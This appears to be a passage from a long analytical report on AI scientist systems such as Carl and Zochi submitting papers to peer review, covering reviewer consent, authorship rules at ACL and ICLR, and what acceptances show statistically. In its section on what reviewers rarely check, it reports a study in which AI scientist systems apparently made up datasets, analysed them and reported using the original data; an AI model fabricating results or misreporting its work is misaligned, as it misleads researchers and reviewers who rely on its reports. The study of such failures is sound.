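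Panda's refusal also weakens Autoscience's complaint that Sakana AI had picked a niche venue. A company that asks first can submit only where the organisers agree, and organisers may be more willing to agree if the experiment suits their workshop's theme. Sakana AI, however, says it chose ICBINB for its broad range of topics.

### The case for asking reviewers

Most of the criticism appeared as short posts on X. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, an assistant professor of computer science at UC San Diego, objected that companies were using peer-reviewed venues for their "human evals", or evaluations of an AI system by people, and that "no one consented to providing this free labor". Panda wrote that submitting AI-generated papers without giving workshop organisers the right to refuse them showed a "lack of respect for human reviewers' time". Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

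- Reviewers volunteer their time to judge research for their field.
- Intology and Autoscience used that time to test and advertise their products.
- Anyone who wants to use volunteers' work for a different purpose has to ask them.

The companies should therefore have asked for consent. Ammanabrolu's criticism of "all these AI scientist papers" was too broad, because ICBINB's organisers had agreed and its reviewers could opt out.

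Reviewing is voluntary and takes time. TechCrunch cites a survey by the journal *Nature* in which 40 per cent of academics reported spending two to four hours on a single review. The workload is also growing. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, received 12,345 submissions in 2023 and 17,491 in 2024.

Intology cites its single submission to ACL as a sign of restraint, but it had also sent at least two papers to workshops. CS-ReFT received three reviews, *Siege* reportedly received two and *Tempest* received at least three, for a total of about eight or more. At two to four hours each, eight reviews take 16 to 32 hours. Autoscience's five submissions probably took reviewers a similar amount of time. The conferences handled thousands of papers, so neither company overwhelmed the reviewers.

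But a volunteer might want to refuse even a small burden. Intology also decided on its own how many papers were reasonable, whereas Sakana AI agreed the number with the organisers. Another company might submit more, since AI systems can produce papers cheaply. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who worked on Sakana AI's system, put the cost at about $140 a paper, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. If three reviewers spend two hours each on such a paper, their work is worth more than the paper cost to produce at any rate above about $23 an hour. Short workshop papers may take less time to review, but even at one hour per review the threshold is only about $47. Human authors usually spend far more time on a paper than its reviewers do, which limits how many papers they can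 submit.

The companies' own statements support the claim that they were testing and advertising products. Cowan told Buntz that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building". Intology advertised "unanimously positive reviews" in a post on X. In its ACL announcement, it included a sign-up form for a trial version of Zochi and said it had demonstrated autonomous research "to showcase our system's potential".

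Publicity wasn't the only purpose. Cowan said that peer review also contributes to the scientific community, and *Tempest* gave the field a working tool. The reviewers were judging research, as they had volunteered to do, but they were also unknowingly testing a product.

Autoscience argues that who or what created sound research "should not lead to automatic disqualification", and Intology wants contributions "judged by their substance rather than their source". Neither company was directly answering the critics. Autoscience published its statement 16 days before the TechCrunch article, and Intology published its statement about two months after the article, without mentioning the dispute. TechCrunch quotes no reply from either company.

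The principle is reasonable, but it concerns whether a venue should accept a good paper by an AI system. A reviewer could agree that it should accept the paper and still want to know about the test beforehand. The principle might justify hiding a paper's origin if reviewers would otherwise mark it down out of prejudice. Sakana AI takes that risk seriously, but ICBINB's procedure largely avoids it because reviewers knew that some papers were AI-generated but not which ones, so they had to judge each paper on its substance.

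Whether the companies had to ask depends partly on whether the reviewers were subjects in an experiment. Sakana AI's university partner treated the project as research on people. Cowan told Undark that Autoscience wants Carl's experiments to meet the ethical standards of an academic institution, and that Carl's built-in rules include not using human subjects. Those rules cover the experiments Carl runs, but Autoscience's own test of Carl involved human reviewers, and the company publicised their verdicts as evidence of Carl's abilities. Neither Autoscience nor Intology appears to have sought an ethics review.

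Whose consent is needed is also debatable. Reviewers agree to assess whatever the organisers assign them, so the organisers' permission might be enough. Panda's complaint about the right to refuse mainly concerns organisers, while Ammanabrolu's concerns the unpaid reviewers. ICBINB met both demands, which took a paragraph in its guidelines and perhaps a few reassigned papers.

### Comparable papers by people

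The critics' argument is too broad if it means that companies may never use peer review for publicity without asking the reviewers. If a software company advertised that a conference had accepted its researchers' paper about its new database, the approval of unpaid reviewers would help sell the database, but few people would say that the company needed their consent.

The two cases differ, though, in what the reviewers know. The reviewers of the database paper know which product they are assessing, so they can ask whether it is as fast as the company claims and reject the paper if the evidence is poor. The reviewers of CS-ReFT could assess a method for fine-tuning language models, but the product Intology wanted to promote was Zochi. They couldn't ask how many other papers it had written or how much people had helped, because they didn't know Zochi existed. This suggests a narrower rule,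 that a company should ask first if it wants to use the reviewers' decision to measure something it is hiding from them.

Suppose a doctoral student has a language model come up with an idea, write the code and draft the text, then checks everything and submits the paper without mentioning the model. The AI's share of the work could be as large as Zochi's share of *Tempest*, but the student only wants a publication and isn't testing or selling the model. The narrower rule doesn't apply, and neither does Ammanabrolu's complaint about evaluations. Panda's objection might, because it also covers submitting "AI papers" without contacting the reviewers. The student may still have done wrong by hiding the model's role, but that is a failure of disclosure, which would be wrong even if no company were running a test.

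The companies' arguments lead to sensible conclusions in both cases but don't settle the question of consent. The database paper and the student's paper both deserve acceptance if their substance is good, whoever or whatever wrote them. The student's single paper takes as much of the reviewers' time as *Tempest* did. A student who used the model to submit 20 papers would burden reviewers more than Intology did, even with no product to sell.

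A disclosure rule would deal with the student's paper. ICLR's 2026 conference, for example, required authors to disclose any use of language models. But a company could follow such a rule without mentioning that it was testing a product, so the organisers would have to ask about that separately. They would also have to rely on honest answers. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that journals and conferences usually lack the tools to detect AI-generated contributions reliably. The public learned about Carl and Zochi in 2025 because their makers wanted publicity.

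### Paid evaluation

Alexander Doria, a co-founder of the AI startup Pleias, proposed moving such tests out of peer review. In posts on X that TechCrunch quoted, Doria called for a "regulated company/public agency" that would evaluate AI-generated studies for a price. The researchers evaluating the studies would be "fully compensated for their time".

Under this proposal, evaluators would know what they were agreeing to. Three reviews of four hours each, at $100 an hour, would cost $1,200 per paper, or $6,000 for all five of Carl's known submissions, a small sum for a company that later raised $14 million. A paid service could also check more than volunteers have time for, such as whether the code reproduces the results.

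An agency that depended on fees from AI companies would have a reason to please them, which may be why Doria wants it to be regulated or public. The agency would also have to include papers written by people, without telling the evaluators which ones they were. Otherwise the evaluators would know that every paper came from an AI system, and the companies would lose the blind comparison that makes peer review attractive as a test.

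Even then, a good mark from a paid panel would carry less prestige than acceptance at ICLR or ACL. Cowan wanted Carl to build credibility the way human scientists do, which is by publishing at such venues. In March 2025, according to AI News, Autoscience intended to propose a workshop at NeurIPS 2025 for papers by autonomous research systems. Its reviewers would have known they were volunteering to read papers by AI systems, but acceptance there would have been weaker evidence that Carl could compete with human researchers, because it would not have been competing against their papers.

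## Who may be named as author, and what conferences require

Zochi's papers list only people as authors. The CS-ReFT paper lists Zhou alone, *Tempest* lists Zhou and Arel, and Zochi appears in the acknowledgements. Anyone who cites the jailbreaking method in *Tempest* therefore credits Zhou and Arel, although both have stated in print that an AI system made the main intellectual contribution.

Readers normally assume that a paper's authors did the intellectual work, deserve the credit for it and will answer for its mistakes. This is usually true when people do the research. But Intology says its software, Zochi, did nearly all the work, while Zochi's developers get the credit and are the only ones who can answer for the paper.

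### Why conferences want a person on the author line

*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires every author to meet four conditions. ACL approved this version in June 2024, so it applied when Intology submitted *Tempest*. The table compares the conditions with Intology's account of who did what.

| Condition | Zochi | Zhou and Arel |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution to the conception or design, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data | Yes | Doubtful: people chose the field and checked the results |
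| Drafting the paper, or revising it critically for important intellectual content | Yes | Doubtful: people made final edits and minor fixes |
| Approving the final version | No | Yes |
| Agreeing to answer for the accuracy and integrity of the work | No | Yes |

Under the policy, contributors who meet only some of the conditions belong in the acknowledgements, where Zochi appears. Applied strictly, it might put Zhou and Arel there too, and the paper would then have no author, a case the policy doesn't cover.

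A more lenient reading is possible. Intology says its researchers remain responsible for "interpreting results", which would count towards the first condition. They also defended the paper's content when they wrote the rebuttal. But the more of this work they did, the weaker the claim that Zochi worked independently.

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service, and ACM, a large society of computer scientists, also tie authorship to contribution and responsibility. The main reason for requiring a responsible person is that a conference can ask that person for the data, reject their paper or bar them from submitting again. Software has no career to protect, and its makers may replace it. Intology, for example, was already describing the Zochi that wrote the workshop papers as an earlier system by the time it announced the ACL acceptance.

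This credits people with ideas that, by their own account, they did not have. If a supervisor put only their own name on a student's paper and thanked the student for the hypothesis, the experiments and the writing, most academics would call it misconduct. The omission might harm other researchers, though not Zochi. If two job applicants each listed an ACL paper, an employer who read only the author lines would not know that one had done the research and the other had supervised a program.

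Intology says that people have to take responsibility, and it encourages others to list AI systems in the acknowledgements too. Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person, but not to credit that person with the idea. A conference could print one line for who or what did the research and another for who is responsible for it.

It is also debatable which people should get the credit. ACL's programme chairs noted in 2023 that it could go to the model's developers, the people who wrote its training data or the user who generated the text. Credit for *Tempest* is fairly easy to assign because Intology's staff both developed Zochi and used it. It would be harder to assign for a paper that a customer produced with Zochi.

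Naming an author also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer concerns about a paper. Intology, for instance, does not appear to have publicly addressed the contradictory parameter count in the CS-ReFT paper. ACL has since strengthened its rules. In the policy as revised in 2025, Cahill and colleagues treat failing to respond in good faith to reasonable concerns about a published paper as a breach of scientific integrity, which can lead to a public correction or, rarely, a retraction. The policy covers *Tempest*, which misreported a rival method's result, but not papers at ICLR workshops.

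### The rules when the companies submitted

ICLR's 2025 *Call for Papers* allowed language models as a "general-purpose assist tool". Authors were fully responsible for anything a model wrote under their names, and language models were "not eligible for authorship". A system that supplies the idea, the experiments and the text is hard to describe as an assist tool, so the CS-ReFT paper might have broken these rules if Intology had submitted it to the main conference.

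But Intology and Autoscience sent their papers to workshops, and under the same document each workshop was responsible for issuing its own call for contributions. It is unclear whether the workshops that accepted the papers adopted the main conference's rule, relaxed it or had no rule on AI. Outsiders can't check this for Carl's short papers because their workshops are unnamed.

ICLR's Code of Ethics applied more widely, to everyone taking part in the conference. The 2025 guide for authors doesn't mention language models, but ICLR used it to remind authors of the code. ICLR later quoted the code as requiring that "all contributions to the research must be acknowledged". Zochi's workshop papers met this requirement, at least in their public versions.

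Undark described a paper by Carl as having software among its authors, though it may only have meant that Carl did the writing. If the submission's author line named Carl, it would have conflicted with the main conference's rule, but not necessarily with the workshop's.

Autoscience said it withdrew the short papers because there were no guidelines for autonomous AI researchers. This was partly right. ICLR had already decided that a language model couldn't be an author, but its 2025 call for papers didn't mention papers that an AI system had produced from start to finish.

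ACL had considered such papers more directly. Its policy on AI assistance lists six kinds of use for a language model. The first is help with the language, which authors needn't disclose if it is only proofreading. The last is "new ideas + new text", where the model supplies both, as Zochi did. In 2023, ACL's programme chairs wrote that someone who contributed both would normally be a co-author, which a model cannot be. They discouraged such submissions, but invited anyone who made one to persuade the reviewers that ACL should allow it and that the content was correct, original and properly referenced.

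The 2024 policy states only that a generative model can't meet the requirements of co-authorship. It contains neither the discouragement nor the invitation, and it leaves open whether people may submit such a paper under their own names. ACL Rolling Review's current call for papers makes this more confusing, because it lists "new ideas + new text" among appropriate uses and then repeats the sentence about co-authorship.

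The rule on disclosure was clearer. Cahill and colleagues required authors to disclose fully, in the acknowledgements, any use of AI to create content. The published version of *Tempest* includes this disclosure, but the anonymous copy sent to reviewers probably had no acknowledgements.

The ACL Rolling Review submission form also has authors complete a checklist on responsible research. The last question is whether they used AI assistants "in your research, coding, or writing". Authors who answer yes must explain the use or point to the section of the paper that explains it. Reviewers take the checklist into account, and a misleading answer can lead to desk rejection, where the organisers reject a paper without relying on the reviewers' verdict. The reviewers of *Tempest* would have learned from a full answer that an AI system had done most of the work, but they would have learned very little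 from a bare "yes", because an author who had only used ChatGPT to tidy up a paragraph might give the same answer.

Intology's answer may never have become public. ACL published the checklists of accepted papers in 2023 and later stopped. Its reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, announced that publication would resume with ACL 2025, but the service's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) gives a later conference, EMNLP 2025, as the starting point.

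Two other ACL rules could have affected *Tempest*. Authors had to declare similar papers under review elsewhere, and the workshop version, *Siege*, was probably under review at the same time. The overlap was probably allowed, since ICLR describes workshops as venues without published proceedings, but it isn't known whether Intology declared it. On 25 April 2025, ACL began requiring researchers who discover a new way to attack a model to give its developers at least 30 days' notice before publishing. This rule probably didn't apply, because Zhou had already posted *Siege* in March. Intology says it follows responsible disclosure protocols.

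No public evidence shows that either company broke a rule. A firmer verdict on *Tempest* would depend on the checklist and on whether Zhou and Arel did enough to qualify as authors. A firmer verdict on the workshop papers would depend on each workshop's call for papers and on what the companies wrote when they submitted.

### What the rules require now

ICLR's rules for 2026 explicitly cover papers like Zochi's. Authors must disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and in the submission form. A human author must be accountable for the work even if a model produces "an entire piece of research". A company could therefore submit a paper like the one on CS-ReFT if it disclosed the system's role and a person took responsibility. Authors who break the rules risk desk rejection.

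While the 2026 reviews were under way, ICLR announced that it was rejecting papers for extensive, undisclosed use of language models. Detection software would pick out suspicious papers, but the organisers would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims. Careful but undisclosed AI work could easily pass this check. The announcement doesn't give the number of papers rejected.

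The newest version, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for the 2027 conference, is more detailed. It requires a separate section on AI use in every paper. Authors must disclose whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results. Disclosure is only recommended for finding a research topic, brainstorming and drafting parts of the text. Under these rules, Intology would have to report that Zochi came up with the tree search in *Tempest*, but would not have to report that Zochi chose to work on attacks that run over several messages. The suggested wording also includes a list of tasks for which authors did not use AI, which would show what people did more clearly than Zochi's three-sentence acknowledgements.

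In 2025, NeurIPS welcomed the use of any suitable tool, as long as authors documented their methods clearly. ICML's 2026 reviewing policy lets authors require reviewers who use no language models. Other reviewers may use one to understand a paper or polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper. Reviewers who break the rule they were assigned may have their own submissions rejected.

In the largest known enforcement action, ACL rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for its 2026 conference because they cited literature that didn't exist. Software flagged the suspicious references, and senior organisers confirmed that they were not real. The authors had to use the normal resubmission process. The rule applied whether a person or a language model had invented the reference, so the number of rejections doesn't show how many of the papers AI had written.

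EACL, the association's European conference, has announced a harsher penalty for 2027. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and bar all of the paper's authors from its 2027 and 2028 conferences. Such a ban needs a human author to be effective, since barring Zochi would not stop Intology from submitting.

ACL has also begun to limit submissions. From October 2026, one person may be an author on at most 20 submissions and first author on at most five. A paper is guaranteed a review only if a qualified reviewer vouches for it and agrees to serve, and each reviewer can do this for at most two papers. A company that wanted guaranteed reviews for 50 AI-generated papers would need 25 qualified reviewers.

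None of these rules can be traced to Carl or Zochi. ICLR attributed its 2026 policies to the increased use of language models in general. ACL Rolling Review (2026) attributed its limits to an unsustainable number of submissions. It cited a May 2026 round in which 38 per cent of about 17,000 papers came from authors with no available publication record.

### A conference for AI authors

AI News reported that Autoscience wanted to help shape the new rules, but it is unclear whether Autoscience submitted its proposal for a NeurIPS workshop or whether the workshop took place.

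In October 2025, Agents4Science, a separate conference organised by researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI, required an AI system to be the first author of every paper. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) argues that bans on AI authorship encourage researchers to hide or play down what AI contributed. That is plausible for an academic who wants credit for a paper, but Intology and Autoscience had the opposite incentive because they were promoting their systems.

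Agents4Science allowed people to advise the AI and be co-authors, but wanted the AI to do the coding, figures and writing. It also welcomed papers with no human input. This gave AI systems credit without making them accountable, and the organisers still relied on human co-authors to check the references.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three language models scored each complete submission from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 also went to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48.

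The AI reviewers' scores differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 2.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.2. On the papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.9 points on average and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini's review of one paper included the words "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the paper's results were incomplete or cherry-picked.

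On the conference's four-stage scale, AI did at least 95 per cent of the work at every stage in 23.3 per cent of complete submissions but only 14.9 per cent of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work involved more human help. However, the percentages correspond to only about 59 submissions and seven acceptances, a success rate of 12 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than one time in ten. The figures also rely on authors' own ratings of how much AI contributed to their papers.

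Invented references were common. The organisers' software searched the web for every reference and flagged at least one as suspicious in 142 submissions (56 per cent) and none in the other 111. Some of the flagged references may have been false alarms because the search was automated, but under EACL's 2027 rule a paper could have lost its place for any that people confirmed were invented.

Only about eight of the papers accepted at Agents4Science used a specialised research agent like Carl or Zochi, and most relied on general-purpose models. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) submitted work by a specialised system, which they describe in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. They chose the conference because it was dedicated to AI-driven research, and used its reviews to identify weaknesses in their system.

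Agents4Science lets authors submit the same papers elsewhere. At an ACL conference, however, the AI would have to be named in the acknowledgements instead of the author list, and a paper with no human author would need one.

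## What acceptance shows about research ability

In its ACL announcement, Intology called Zochi "the first PhD-level agent" and pointed out that most doctoral students in computer science spend several years before publishing at such a conference. To get from one accepted paper to a general level of ability, a reader has to grant four premises:

1. The conference accepted the paper.
2. Acceptance tracks the quality of research.
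3. The system did the work.
4. The paper is typical of what the system produces.

Nobody appears to dispute that *Tempest* was accepted. If Intology's account is right, Zochi also did most of the work, although people chose the field, picked the paper and, as Scientific American noted, dealt with the reviewers. Most of the remaining doubt is about how well acceptance indicates quality and whether *Tempest* is typical of Zochi's papers. The same questions apply to the workshop papers, which had to meet a lower standard.

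### Chance and the workshop results

Carl got three of four short papers into workshops. Suppose that these workshops accepted 65 per cent of submissions, the middle of the range Intology gives. An average submitter with four papers would then get at least three accepted with probability

4 × 0.65³ × 0.35 + 0.65⁴ ≈ 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56

The first term is the chance of exactly three acceptances and the second is the chance of four. Their sum is 48 per cent if the acceptance rate is 60 per cent, and 65 per cent if the rate is 70 per cent, so an ordinary submitter would do at least as well as Carl about half the time.

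The calculation treats the four decisions as independent, which is only roughly true of papers from one system, and nobody has published the acceptance rate for papers as short as Carl's. If Sakana AI is right that the reviewers on average recommended rejection and the organisers overruled them, the acceptances are even weaker evidence of research ability.

Four papers are also too few to show that Carl was only average. A 95 per cent confidence interval for its underlying acceptance rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent, so Carl could be much worse or much better than the typical submitter.

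Autoscience's comparison with Sakana AI is no more informative, since luck alone could easily explain Carl's higher acceptance rate. Sakana AI's result doesn't show that its system was below average either, because at a workshop that accepts 70 per cent of submissions, an average submitter with three papers would get at most one accepted 22 per cent of the time.

Pooling the two companies' results gives slightly more evidence. Carl's full-length paper and Zochi's two workshop papers bring the known total to six acceptances from seven submissions. If the acceptance rate were 65 per cent, an average submitter would do at least that well 23 per cent of the time. But Autoscience and Intology did not have to announce rejections, so there may have been other submissions.

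### How far two committees agree

ACL's main conference accepts about one submission in five, so an acceptance there is harder to attribute to low standards. Luck in the choice of reviewers could still have contributed. The best evidence on the effect of reviewer choice comes from NeurIPS, which has twice sent the same papers to two independent committees.

In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9 per cent. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2021, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions and split each paper's reviewers and area chairs into two groups, without telling them about the experiment. The results cover 882 papers.

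| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0 per cent. If both had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the disagreement rises to 26.6 per cent.

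In the experiment's best-known result, one committee rejected about half (50.6 per cent) of the papers that the other accepted. It accepted only 14.9 per cent of the papers that the other rejected. A paper accepted by one committee was therefore more than three times as likely to be accepted by the other as a paper the first had rejected, so the committees were clearly responding to something in the papers rather than choosing at random.

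A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose that a committee's average score is the sum of a quality that every committee would see and luck that differs from one committee to the next. In 2021, the two committees' final scores had a correlation of 0.586. If both parts follow a normal distribution and the scores have a variance of 1, quality accounts for 0.586 of that variance and luck for 0.414. A conference that accepts the top fifth sets its bar at 0.84. A paper of exactly average quality gets in if its luck alone exceeds 0.84, which has probability

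1 − Φ(0.84 / √0.414) ≈ 0.10

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A paper better than 90 per cent of the submissions gets in about 59 per cent of the time. Real decisions involve more than scores, and neither experiment covered ACL, but the model suggests that *Tempest* was more likely a well-above-average submission than a lucky average one.

The NeurIPS experiment also bears on the meta-review score of 4 that Intology advertised, which the company says put *Tempest* in the top 8.2 per cent. The two NeurIPS committees agreed much less about the best papers than about acceptance. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Committees consider breadth of interest as well as quality when they choose these papers, so the comparison with a meta-review score is loose, but another area chair could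 easily have given *Tempest* a different score.

Zochi's earlier work received "unanimously positive reviews", but a unanimous committee doesn't guarantee that another would agree. Of the 203 disputed papers at NeurIPS, 24 had two unanimous committees that reached opposite decisions.

When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs about the disagreements, 48 per cent of the answers described a borderline paper. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as a flawed method, an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Different reviewers might have objected to the close predecessors of Carl's paper on refusal, or to the router in Zochi's CS-ReFT paper, which could not work as described.

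Submissions have multiplied since the 2021 experiment. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated the same kind of disagreement at ICLR from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025. Huang separated differences between papers from differences between reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on about 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. The method probably understates the disagreement, since it gave 21.9 per cent when tested against the 26.6 per cent measured at NeurIPS. The estimate covers ICLR's main conference but not its workshops, where Carl's and Zochi's first papers went.

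Agreement between committees is only an indirect measure of quality, because two committees can share the same mistaken preferences. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who had run the 2014 experiment, followed up on its papers. They attributed half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion and found no correlation between accepted papers' scores and their later citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of merit, but if Cortes and Lawrence are right, acceptance is better evidence that *Tempest* was not a poor paper than that it was an excellent one.

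The rebuttal, which people wrote for *Tempest*, may also affect the outcome. At NeurIPS in 2021, committees accepted 22.7 per cent of the duplicated papers and 25.8 per cent of the others. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that the gap may have arisen because some authors put much less effort into answering the committee that seemed less likely to accept their paper. If so, a good rebuttal would raise the chance of acceptance by a few percentage points on average, though perhaps by much more for a borderline paper.

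### What reviewers rarely check

Even if two committees agree closely, both can miss a problem in material that neither examined, which for a machine learning paper often includes the code.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) point out in *Position* that code is hard to assess even when it is public. Many authors don't share any, and the proportion of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five machine learning and computer vision conferences in the study. Even public code may differ from the method in the paper, or contain a mistake that readers can't see from the paper, such as training on the test data.

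A paper's text is a poor substitute for its code. Raff, whose study Hicsonmez and colleagues cite, tried to rebuild 255 published methods without consulting the authors' code. Raff succeeded for 63.5 per cent of them, counting a paper as a success if at least three quarters of its claims held up.

Some checks would take reviewers little time. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit their result files together with the script that computes the scores, so that reviewers can run it. Five experienced reviewers tried this with two scripts. The short one took about five minutes and the long one took 45 minutes to an hour. Running the script would catch a wrongly calculated score, but not forged result files.

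Raw data is a particular concern with AI scientist systems. Undark describes a study in which Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues tested Sakana AI's second system and another called Agent Laboratory. The researchers had added noise to a dataset, which made a perfect score impossible, but Sakana AI's system reported accuracies of 95 and sometimes 100 per cent. Both systems seem to have made up datasets at times, analysed those, and reported using the original.

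A reviewer who had only the finished paper might be impressed by a result of 100 per cent that would seem absurd to anyone who knew about the noise. Shah proposes that journals and conferences audit the code and the logs of the research process. Autoscience and Intology both say that their staff checked the code and results before submission. If those checks were careful, they may well have caught this kind of fabrication, but the assurance then comes from the companies rather than from peer review.

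References are easier to check than data, yet reviewers miss invented ones too. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences. Their software extracted about 740,000 references. It compared those that seemed to come from computational linguistics venues or preprint servers with databases of real papers, and flagged any without a close match. The researchers then looked up the flagged references by hand.

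The researchers found 295 papers with at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Fourteen were in the main programme of ACL 2025, which also included *Tempest*. They made up 0.8 per cent of the papers in that programme, compared with 3.8 per cent at the conference's workshops. The true numbers are probably higher, because the software checked only some of the references and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

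Reviewers could easily have missed these references. Half the papers in the collection cite 39 works or more, and about two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious entries. To notice them, a reviewer would have to know the cited literature very well or look up every title. Sakai and colleagues also warn against treating an invented reference as proof that an AI system wrote the paper, since authors can copy a bad entry from a search engine or a reference manager.

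Ordinary mistakes get past reviewers even more often. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 search 2,500 published machine learning papers for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and tables that contradict the text. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. In 23.8 per cent of the ICLR papers and 30.8 per cent of the NeurIPS papers, it found at least one error that might affect how readers interpret or reproduce the work. Human experts checked 316 of the flagged errors and confirmed 83.2 per cent. The software found only 60 per cent of the errors planted in a separate test, so it may also have missed many in the published papers.

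These figures partly support Zochi's case, because they show that many papers by people contain errors that careful readers can find, as Zochi's two main papers do. A critic who dismissed *Tempest* for misreporting a rival's result would also have to dismiss much of the human literature. But the figures weaken Zochi's case too, because they show that acceptance is poor evidence that a paper's details are correct.

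Papers by AI systems may also benefit more than others from what reviewers overlook. *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an AI scientist system of the same name, compares several such systems using software that imitates a reviewer. On a scale from 1 to 4, every system scored highest on clarity (2.5 to 3.1) and lowest on soundness (1.1 to 2.3). When people write papers, clear prose is often a sign that they understand their experiment. But a language model can write clearly about an experiment that makes no sense, so a hurried reviewer who takes clear prose as a sign of understanding will be too generous.

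Reviewers who know the problem well are harder to impress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers who had written papers on two problems assessed papers by AI agents on the same problems. The AI papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and one of the reviewers, David Africa, thought the results looked like the product of "post hoc choices". Two papers are a small sample, and these reviewers probably knew that AI agents had done the work. But few conference reviewers have spent months on the exact question a submission addresses.

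### How many papers were behind the one

Even a perfect review process would assess only the papers it received. Intology sent ACL a single paper and hasn't said how many Zochi had finished.

Suppose that a conference would accept a share q of a system's papers. If the system writes n papers, the chance that at least one of them is good enough to get in is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the staff can tell which paper would be accepted, they need to submit only that one, and outsiders will see one submission and one acceptance. The table compares three systems: a weak one, one that matches the average ACL submitter, and a strong one.

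| Papers written (n) | Weak system (q = 5%) | Average submitter (q = 20%) | Strong system (q = 50%) | Strong system's chance divided by weak system's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 88% | 6.1 |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 97% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 99.9% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | 100% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 1.1 |

The last column shows how strongly an acceptance supports the view that the system is strong. If a system writes only one paper, a strong system is ten times as likely as a weak one to get it accepted. If it writes 50, either kind would almost certainly get at least one accepted, so an acceptance hardly helps to tell them apart.

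*ScientistOne* gives a real example, although the reviewer was software. The system wrote three papers on each of five research tasks, and the software accepted 6 of the 15, or 40 per cent. When only the strongest paper for each task is counted, the acceptance rate is four out of five, or 80 per cent, close to the 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³) that the formula predicts. A reader who saw only the selected papers would have thought the system twice as successful as it was.

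The formula exaggerates the effect for human review because it assumes that the staff can predict the reviewers' decisions, but they can't know which paper will draw a lucky set of reviewers. If the staff judge quality perfectly but can't foresee luck, and submit the best of ten papers, the weak system's chance in the model based on the NeurIPS correlation is about 27 per cent instead of 40. The strong system is then 3.4 times as likely to succeed as the weak one, instead of 2.5 times.

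Real staff would judge papers less accurately than that. Authors surveyed at NeurIPS in 2021 typically gave their papers a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 25 per cent. When one of an author's papers was accepted and another rejected, the author had ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. Similarly, when Miyai and colleagues selected papers written by their own AI scientist system, an AI reviewer scored the selected papers higher on average than the full set, but they weren't always the highest-scoring ones.

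The worse Intology's staff are at picking good papers, the closer the submitted paper is to a random sample of the system's output, and the more its acceptance reflects the system's usual standard. So a critic who says the staff couldn't tell which papers were good can't also say that their choice explains the acceptance.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gives a fuller account, reporting four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with a chain of six language model agents. Three failed while the agents were building or evaluating the method. The fourth led to a paper that Agents4Science accepted. An announcement that mentioned only this paper would have been accurate, but readers would not have known about the three failures.

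For Zochi, n could be anywhere from 1 to 50 or so. If it is 1, the acceptance deserves full weight as evidence of research ability. Intology can settle this by publishing n. Until it does, the top row of the table is best read as the most favourable case.

### Why one acceptance counts for more with a person

Intology could fairly object that universities and employers also judge people by their accepted papers, and that nobody asks a doctoral student with an ACL paper how many drafts they discarded. The reviewers of *Tempest* applied their usual standards, and since they presumably didn't know who or what had written it, they had no reason to favour it. Reviewers who know that an AI system did the work may even mark it down. Demanding more evidence from Zochi than from a student can look like changing the standard because a machine has met it.

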